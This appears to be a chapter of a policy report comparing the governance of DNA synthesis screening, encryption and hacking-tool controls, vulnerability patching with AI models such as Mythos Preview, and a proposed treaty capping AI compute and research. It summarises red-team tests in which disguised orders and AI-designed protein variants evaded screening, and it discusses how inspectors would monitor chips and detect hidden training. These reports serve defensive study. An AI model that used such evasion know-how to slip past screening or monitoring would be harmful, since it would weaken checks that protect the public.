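The US Department of Health and Human Services published its first guidance on screening DNA synthesis orders in 2010, and compliance was voluntary. By the time the department updated the guidance in October 2023, officials were also worried that AI would help people design or make dangerous organisms. Later that month, President Biden's executive order on AI directed agencies to make screening a condition of research funding.

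| Date | US policy | Who had to comply | Shortest order covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Department guidance | Nobody, voluntary | 200 bases |
| 2024 | White House framework | Federally funded buyers | 200 bases, later 50 |
| 2026 | National policy | Federally funded buyers | 50 bases |

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), aimed for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that followed the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. Companies would check stretches of at least 200 bases from April 2025 and stretches of 50 from October 2026, when they would also look for sets of short orders that could be combined into something dangerous.

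The length limit has the same weakness as a compute threshold. As scientists get better at joining short pieces of DNA, a limit that once caught most dangerous orders has to be lowered, and each reduction means screening more harmless orders and getting more false alarms.

President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. On May 5, he signed a new order that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for extending screening to research that receives no federal money. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. In the meantime, companies and universities did not know which rules would apply.

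The new policy relies less on companies' own assurances. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening tools, verify the tools, and run mock attacks on both the tools and suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, approved suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

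NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable but criticizes it for leaving out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. According to an estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding. That is impressive coverage for a rule that needed no new law, but someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny would order without federal funding.

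A supplier that sells only to private customers saves money by not screening, so companies that do screen have a commercial reason to want a law that makes their competitors screen too. In June 2026, leaders of several American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private buyers, but neither has passed.

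*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes three researchers' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for all its new work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that a buyer could split an order into short pieces across several suppliers, so that none saw the whole order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch.

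### Britain, the European Union and the reach of the US market

Britain published screening guidance for DNA sellers and their customers in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening mandatory as part of a Biotech Act. The rule would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit the companies, and penalties could reach 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. A bill in New Zealand would also make screening mandatory, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

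Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could achieve much of what a treaty would. Buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies have to meet American requirements to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that US regulation could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, since a company that screens some orders may find it easiest to screen them all. Like the plan described earlier, in which countries would exclude AI products from uncertified jurisdictions, this gives companies a reason to comply only if they want access to the market, and a small supplier can do without American customers.

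### Three tests of screening

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt ran the best-known test of the suppliers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, and reported it in 2024. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, disguising the orders in simple ways, and 36 companies filled them. The orders were legal because US rules control the complete virus but not the fragments. The buyer was a real biosecurity organization, so a company that checked the customer might have found nothing wrong, though a careful one could have discovered that the organization did no laboratory work.

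The test shows that screening was easy to get past, including at companies that screened orders voluntarily. The buyers would still have needed to assemble the fragments and make the result work, so the test does not show that they could have made a virus.

The funder Sentinel Bio wants 90 percent of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030 (Joshua Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). In the MIT exercise, by comparison, about 5 percent refused the orders. Sentinel Bio also wants attackers to be too unsure of who screens well to know which company to try. The new US policy may make that harder, because the government will publish a list of approved suppliers, and anyone can work out which companies are missing from it.

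A team led by Microsoft researchers tested sequence-screening software in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. The software looks for similarity to known threats, but AI design tools can propose proteins that may function like a known threat despite having a quite different sequence. Working only on computers, the team used such tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening programs. The results varied widely, and the worst program flagged only 23 percent.

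The researchers warned the developers privately and helped them repair the programs before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws. The developers updated three of the four programs. Afterward, the programs flagged 72 percent of the altered versions on average, and 97 percent of those most likely to still work according to computer predictions. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3 percent would be harmful. IBBIS now decides which researchers may see the sensitive data.

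The updates show that screening can keep up with a new kind of threat if someone finds the weakness first and the developers cooperate. They don't settle the matter, because design tools will improve too. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening against lists will increasingly miss AI-generated agents, and recommends using AI in the screening as well. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

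The third test was the *Guardian*'s order in 2006, and its result was similar to MIT's eighteen years later. Between the two tests, companies had written codes, founded a consortium and bought better software, but nobody had been able to make all of them use the software well.

### Synthesizers on the laboratory bench

All this screening depends on researchers buying DNA from a company. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so nobody outside needs to see the sequence. This change resembles the move from giant enrichment plants to centrifuges, because production spreads from a few known sites to many ordinary buildings.

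For now, benchtop DNA synthesizers mostly make short pieces of DNA, which take skill to join without errors, and ordering DNA from a company is often cheaper. But in 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative predicted that the machines would be able to make gene-length DNA within two to five years. Manufacturers keep some control after the sale because the machines need software, and often special supplies, that only the manufacturer provides.

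According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework directed manufacturers to build screening into the machines. The 2026 policy goes further. NTI reports that machines sold under it must block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This keeps screening in place even though production has moved. Designers of AI chips could try something similar by making the chips block unapproved work, but a chip's calculations are much harder to interpret than the DNA sequence sent to a synthesizer.

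The requirement covers only new machines. Gronvall notes that many older machines are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or replace them but does not require it. Each year without the rule therefore added machines that can be used outside it for as long as they last.

### How scarce is skill?

DNA is cheap and screening is unreliable, yet there has been no attack with a synthetic virus, plausibly because the laboratory work remains difficult. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, plenty of money and several years to prepare biological attacks, but all of its attacks failed. In 2017, a Canadian team built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Its members had long experience with such viruses, and a novice with the same budget would have been very unlikely to succeed.

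AI could make skill less scarce by giving novices expert advice at every step. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, says AI now outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about technical laboratory skills. Answering those questions well doesn't prove that AI can help a novice do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested directly whether it does.

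Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks in a laboratory, participants attempted tasks, such as growing cells, that together stood in for the skills needed to work with viruses. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and those who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

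Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

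This trial is the best evidence available that practical skill was still a barrier in 2025, but it is weaker evidence that AI made no difference. So few participants finished that a trial of this size would fail to detect a doubling of the completion rate about 70% of the time. The models tested are now more than a year old, and participants had only weeks to learn, while a determined group could take years and recruit someone with training.

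If skill is the main barrier, screening matters most for skilled people, because they have relatively little left to overcome if they can order the DNA unnoticed. A novice would probably fail even with the right DNA. Esvelt similarly says that screening all customers would hinder skilled individuals acting alone.

### What adapted, what failed and what remains untested

As the technology changed, oversight slowly shifted from samples of microbes to orders for DNA, and now to the machines that make DNA. In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that the government make research funding conditional on using suppliers that screen their orders, and the rule will take full effect almost 21 years later. Some of that delay was tolerable in biology because the price of a gene fell only about 100-fold over a similar period and the work remained difficult. If an AI agency took as long,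 almost anyone would be able to obtain the capability it was originally meant to control.

Negotiations to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001. The treaty still gives countries a shared rule to invoke, but it provided no way to detect the Soviet program and provides none to find a small private laboratory. Voluntary screening of DNA orders created common practices, but not every seller followed them.

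Nobody knows how well these measures would stop a real attacker, because there is no publicly known attack with mail-order DNA. Screening may have deterred some people, or hardly anyone may have wanted to attack this way. Customer checks also have little effect on insiders. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, to a scientist who worked with anthrax at a US Army laboratory. Gronvall would therefore put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

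For AI, the nearest equivalent of a DNA order is a request to rent chips or use a hosted model. The cloud company can verify the customer, look for signs of misuse and keep records, and governments could require this without an international inspectorate. These checks are lost when people run a downloaded model on their own hardware, much as they are with a benchtop synthesizer that has no built-in screening. But it takes laboratory skill to turn a synthesizer's output into a working organism that can hurt anyone, while a model that can carry out a cyberattack can do harm without such a step.

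## How cyber governance worked once tools could be copied

A hacking tool is a file, like a downloaded AI model, and copying it leaves the original in place. Governments have tried for more than thirty years to control hacking tools and the encryption that protects people from eavesdroppers, but they never created an international agency to inspect or license either. People today are protected mostly by finding and fixing software flaws and getting everyone to install the fixes. AI put that system under heavy strain in 2026.

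### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Until the end of 1996, the US government classed most encryption products as munitions. From 1992, a company could get quick approval to export mass-market software if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Americans could buy the same software with 128-bit keys.

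Computers were soon fast enough to search the trillion or so possible 40-bit keys. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key from Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations. In January 1997, a Berkeley graduate student found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. That month, the government began to allow exports with 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as much work to search, if the exporter promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. Eighteen months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Officials had set a fixed limit on key length while the cost of computing fell, as they had with the supercomputer thresholds of the same decade.

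Publication was a bigger problem for export controls than cheap computing. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries through the internet. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1994, the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not of a disk containing the code printed in it. PGP's supporters used this distinction to legally export its source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, although the full court later agreed to rehear the case.

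Foreign companies also sold encryption that American companies could not export. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. When the government refused an export license, the American company therefore lost the sale, but the customer could still buy strong encryption from a foreign company. In January 2000, the government lifted most of the restrictions. Companies could then export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could post public encryption source code online after notifying the government.

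The controls had some effect while they lasted. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, so much of the world's ordinary traffic had weak protection, which presumably helped American intelligence. But anyone who looked for stronger encryption could find it. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules had changed, researchers discovered that about a quarter of secure web servers still accepted the weak keys, which put visitors at risk of eavesdropping.

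### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 exporting states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It has no inspectors, and each member licenses exports under its own law. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, the members added "intrusion software" to the lists.

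The controls defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defenses, and then to take data or change how a program runs. They covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate it, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, since people with infected laptops carry it across borders without knowing.

Security researchers objected mainly to the word "technology", which in export law includes knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to show the software's maker that the flaw is real, and the maker may be in another country. Under the rule the US Commerce Department proposed in May 2015, sending that proof abroad could have required a license. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licenses. That autumn, HP withdrew from a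 contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws in phones, because it was unsure how the Japanese rules applied.

The United States dropped its proposal and went back to the other members. In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, as well as ordinary software updates. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

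The controls have had some effect on companies. Italy withdrew the spyware maker Hacking Team's general export license in 2016. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, another spyware maker, with selling to Turkey without a license. But a government can also approve sales that others find alarming. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, did so for NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware.

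Licensing did not control copied tools. In July 2015, an intruder published 400 gigabytes of files from the spyware company Hacking Team, including source code, and criminals were using some of the material within days. Licensing can restrict a spyware company's dealings with its customers because they depend on it for updates and support, but the people who downloaded the leaked files didn't need a license.

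### Codes, norms and conventions

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the market for commercial hacking tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had estimated that more than 80 countries had bought such tools over the previous decade. In April 2025, more than twenty states endorsed a voluntary code of practice for using the tools lawfully, supervising the companies that sell them and avoiding purchases from irresponsible ones. Israel did not endorse the code.

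At the UN, experts from 20 governments, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed in 2015 on 11 norms for how states should behave online. Two of the norms are that states should not knowingly damage another state's critical infrastructure and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. The General Assembly endorsed the norms on December 23. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

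The UN talks continued in a series of temporary groups. In July 2025, states agreed to replace these with a permanent Global Mechanism from 2026. It works by consensus and cannot investigate or punish anyone. The most practical result of the talks so far is probably a directory of contacts, opened in 2024, that officials in more than a hundred countries can use during an incident.

The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention legally binds its roughly 80 parties to criminalize acts such as breaking into computers and to help one another collect evidence. They must also criminalize making or selling hacking tools, but only when the person intends a crime, and the convention exempts authorized testing. These limits avoid the problem that Wassenaar created for researchers. A ban on criminal conduct still applies when the tools are free, but police have to identify the offender, who may live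 in a country that will not cooperate, and Russia and China have not joined the convention.

Russia instead pushed for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. About 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it takes effect after 40 ratifications. Human rights groups and technology companies object that governments could use it to demand data about a wide range of offenses and that it does too little to protect security researchers.

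| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar controls, 2013 | Exporters, through each member's law | A few companies lost licenses or faced charges |
| Pall Mall code, 2025 | Nobody, voluntary for states | None yet on sales or abuse |
| UN norms, 2015 | Nobody, voluntary for states | A contact directory and a standard to cite, but attacks continued |
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | Its parties, by treaty | Similar criminal laws and shared evidence, with no proven fall in crime |
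| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | Its parties, once in force | Too new to judge |

### What grew in place of an agency

The people who run networks built a more useful system for sharing warnings and coordinating responses. In November 1988, a program written by a graduate student spread to perhaps a tenth of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Within weeks, the US Defense Department was funding a center at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such incidents. Other countries set up their own teams, and in 1990 some of them formed an association to exchange warnings. Most national teams have little power to give orders, but they can help because they know whom to call and other teams trust them.

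In 1999, MITRE, an American nonprofit, began a public catalog of security flaws called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). It gives each flaw a number, so software makers, response teams and customers can tell whether they are discussing the same problem. The catalog grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024.

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later. The usual convention, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker produces one sooner. The delay gives users time to update, and the deadline pressures makers who would rather do nothing. No treaty requires this, and China has departed from this practice since 2021 by requiring makers to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, which may let its intelligence services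 see them early.

Liability is the newest part of the system. Software companies have long used their license terms to avoid paying for harm caused by flaws in their products. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also supply security updates, usually for at least five years, or risk fines of up to 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue. A separate directive makes it easier to sue over harmful defects in software sold after December 9, 2026. Both laws largely exempt people who write free software outside a business, so they put more pressure on companies that build products from such code than on the volunteers who maintain it.

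Patching works even when nobody can recall the tools. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and no government could retrieve the copies. But Microsoft had released a patch for the most dangerous flaw they exploited a month earlier. When the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw in May, computers with the patch were safe from the stolen tool. More than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals, still lacked the patch 59 days after its release.

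### Slow patches and few funders

The speed of patching still varies widely. Organizations typically took three months to patch flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to the rating agency Moody's, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. Attackers can be much faster, since they can use a published patch to find the flaw. WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, released an emergency patch on July 17, 2026, and the first attacks came about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

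Patching can be almost complete when one company can reach most of its users. The maker of cPanel, a program for managing web servers, released updates for a serious flaw on April 28, 2026. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* reports that over 98 percent of cPanel servers worldwide are running an updated version. The figure is the company's own, and the rest may still be a lot of servers, but it compares well with the three-month delay that Moody's found.

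The shared services also depend on very few funders. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run the CVE catalog would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. The EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month. A second database makes a complete failure less likely, but it could also leave people working from catalogs that disagree.

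Many widely used programs rely on a handful of people. PHP, a free programming language, is used by about 70 percent of websites whose language is known. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors looks after its security (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). AI tools have brought them a flood of reports. A grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, pays for short-term help (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities. It also had to read over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated earlier ones or described problems nobody could reproduce.

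### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used this system in April 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the project a "differential access program" because defenders get a capability before others do. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits. By late May, about 50 partners had joined and had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

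Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures for serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity, show how quickly the work slowed down once people had to get involved:

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
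| They confirmed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

Nobody had checked some of the 530 reports, because a few maintainers asked for the raw findings. Maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day periods had barely begun and that some maintainers patch without announcing it. It also conceded that it was adding to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked the company to slow down.

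Companies fixed vulnerabilities faster in code they owned because they didn't have to persuade a volunteer in another organization to read a report. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving the details. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so there is a good reason for the secrecy. But it also left the company that built the model as the main source of evidence for its own program's success. An outside body that could examine the findings in confidence would be useful, and it would not need control over chips.

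### How large was the advance?

Whether the restriction was worthwhile depends partly on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of publicly available models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from that of turning a known flaw into a working attack.

Epoch AI measured the second skill by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several of the tests that some people had used to argue that the two models were equally good were run on an earlier version of Mythos Preview or were too easy to separate the models.

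The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Recorded serious vulnerabilities among 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a large increase in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

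Schneier thinks Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He may be right, but Epoch AI's index is fairly strong evidence of a real advance in building attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But as the journalist Quinn noted, the tests could not establish whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

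This is fairly good news for defenders who get a head start. They mostly need to find flaws, which they could do with models already on sale, while the restriction kept the greatest improvement in attack skills from the public. It also suggests that part of Glasswing's benefit came from the $100 million and the attention, much of which a government could have provided without waiting for a new model.

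### The race to patch PHP

The October emergency began with a problem that PHP's developers had partly understood for two years. In 2024, the German government's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a security audit. While fixing one of the flaws it found, a developer noticed signs of another. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody could show that an attacker could use the problem, every possible fix risked breaking other software, and the security team needed consensus to choose one. The work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" caused by how the team made decisions and by its lack of resources.

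The foundation had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but this problem became its top priority only in August. On August 11, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, reported that attackers could exploit the problem to run their own code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The foundation then put several people on the repair full time and worked with the largest web hosts so they could protect their servers before the public release. Journalists called the two resulting flaws PHP2Shell.

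The two PHP flaws stayed secret until a few days before the patches came out on October 21, 71 days after Calif reported them and within the customary 90. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on October 17, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On October 20, somebody posted the flaws' CVE numbers on a public forum. Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026) reports that the EU's response team and Britain's cybersecurity center told organizations to prepare.

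According to InfoQ, many server operators spent that day working out whether they used PHP at all and where to get the update. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers were also running outdated versions. By October 26, one laboratory's decoy systems had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successful attempts on a decoy server that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack, but no sign of mass exploitation.

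Individual victims are harder to rule out. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on October 28 that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected to the US government. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had just withdrawn a similar claim about a European agency because it could not confirm how the attackers got in, so such early reports deserve some caution.

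Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence of overreaction, because the hurried patching may have helped prevent one. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives much of the credit to private warnings to large hosts, but thinks luck also helped, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Repairs were still under way on November 19, when the project patched seven more critical flaws, including one left over from an incomplete October fix (Arghire 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

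### Did early access buy useful time?

The weights of GLM-5.3, an open model that roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, were due on August 28, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If a defender needed a month to find and confirm a flaw, the maintainers needed two weeks to write a patch, and users took three months to install it, the whole process would take about 134 days. A defender who started on the day of the announcement would have finished only about a week before the weights were due, so starting a month later would have left many users unpatched on that date.

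This calculation is rough and probably overstates how clear-cut the outcome is. Some users install a patch within hours, and attackers may take months to make good use of a new model. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already available and not very far behind, so the lead over other models was shorter than 143 days.

The time clearly helped organizations such as Mozilla, which could fix its own code and send the update directly to users. It was less useful to open-source maintainers who already had more reports than they could read, and of very little use to people running servers that don't get updated. Nobody can measure how many attacks Glasswing prevented, because the flaws it found might have stayed hidden without it.

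The PHP case shows that developers need more than time to fix a security problem. PHP's developers made little progress in the two years after the first signs of trouble, then finished the repair in ten weeks once researchers had proved the danger and the foundation had money to pay people to work on it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in the program's support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. That shift seems right, although the money still comes largely from companies whose models are adding to the work.

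## How agency proposals try to stay ahead of falling costs

Nuclear inspectors, DNA companies and software maintainers mostly adapted after a dangerous activity had become cheap. Two recent proposals for AI would instead try to slow the fall in cost. One would restrict both computing power and research. The other would let computing power grow under inspection but hold back better algorithms, because algorithms are much easier to copy than chips.

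### The 2025 draft agreement

The stricter proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think that nobody knows how to build it safely and that it could cause human extinction. The agreement would stop progress toward superintelligence until researchers had learned to build it safely, which might take decades.

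Scher and colleagues propose a coalition of states led by the United States and China, which would form its Executive Council and could later admit other powers to it. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, but the two governments would also check on each other independently, since neither would trust the body alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore recruit nearly every other state by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctioning those that refused.

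The main limits concern the size of training runs and the number of chips in one place:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The top threshold is low enough that the agreement would have prohibited both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they consider setting it too high much worse than setting it too low. The Executive Council could change the thresholds later. It would have only two members, so it could act faster than a conference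 of a hundred states, although two rivals can also deadlock.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Kimi K3, the largest of the open models described earlier, needs about 18 H100s to hold its weights, but a model the size of GLM-5.4 would fit on about five. Under the agreement, many people could therefore still run capable models that developers have already published.

To enforce the limits, Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so they would include existing chips even though tracking only new ones would be easier and new chips will soon outnumber the old.

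Inspectors could start this work with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that they could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Later, mechanisms on the chips might report their location remotely. Inspectors would then need to tell whether the chips at monitored sites were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.

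### Why a cap on compute only buys time

Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of top speed perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, so a group with that many chips would need five years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. But if algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, then after one year the group could do in 12 months what would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations with today's methods. If efficiency rose threefold a year, two years of gains would be enough for the group to pass the equivalent of 10²⁴ operations in 12 months.

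The same problem affects the training runs that the agreement allows. Suppose an AI able to take over most AI research would need 10²⁷ FLOP today. The threshold formula given earlier implies that a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce it after 6.3 years with threefold annual gains, or 3.9 years with sixfold annual gains.

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate and reach the same conclusion. The smallest clusters that inspectors have to monitor would shrink by a factor of three every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor such computers and think it would be wrong to try.

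Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, worth about two years of progress at the threefold rate. The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues for large training runs, described earlier, is far higher. A steady decline in the compute needed would give the coalition time to lower its thresholds, but a discovery like the transformer might come without warning. A method very different from today's deep learning could need so few chips that it would fall below the thresholds.

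### Limits on research

The agreement would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable or that would undermine the agreement's inspections. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

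Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence of restricted research. The coalition could therefore detect forbidden ideas when someone used them on a large scale, but not ideas that someone had tested only on a few chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea." They cite nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents. Governments classify weapons research, but most of it takes place in their own laboratories or under their contracts. AI researchers, by contrast, work in universities and companies around the world and have published many of their best ideas. The encryption controls of the 1990s are a closer comparison. They failed partly because programmers could publish code.

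The boundary would also be hard to draw. A better way to train neural networks might help a self-driving car as much as a general model. The Wassenaar controls on hacking tools ran into a similar problem. An AI agreement might need to exempt safety research too, even though some of it makes models more capable.

Critics also worry about authoritarianism, since governments would be tracking researchers and inspecting computers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivaled power, and that safeguards such as narrow legal powers and multilateral control could limit abuse. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is likely soon, but for someone who thinks it is distant or impossible, the agreement would bring surveillance and a risk of abuse for very little benefit.

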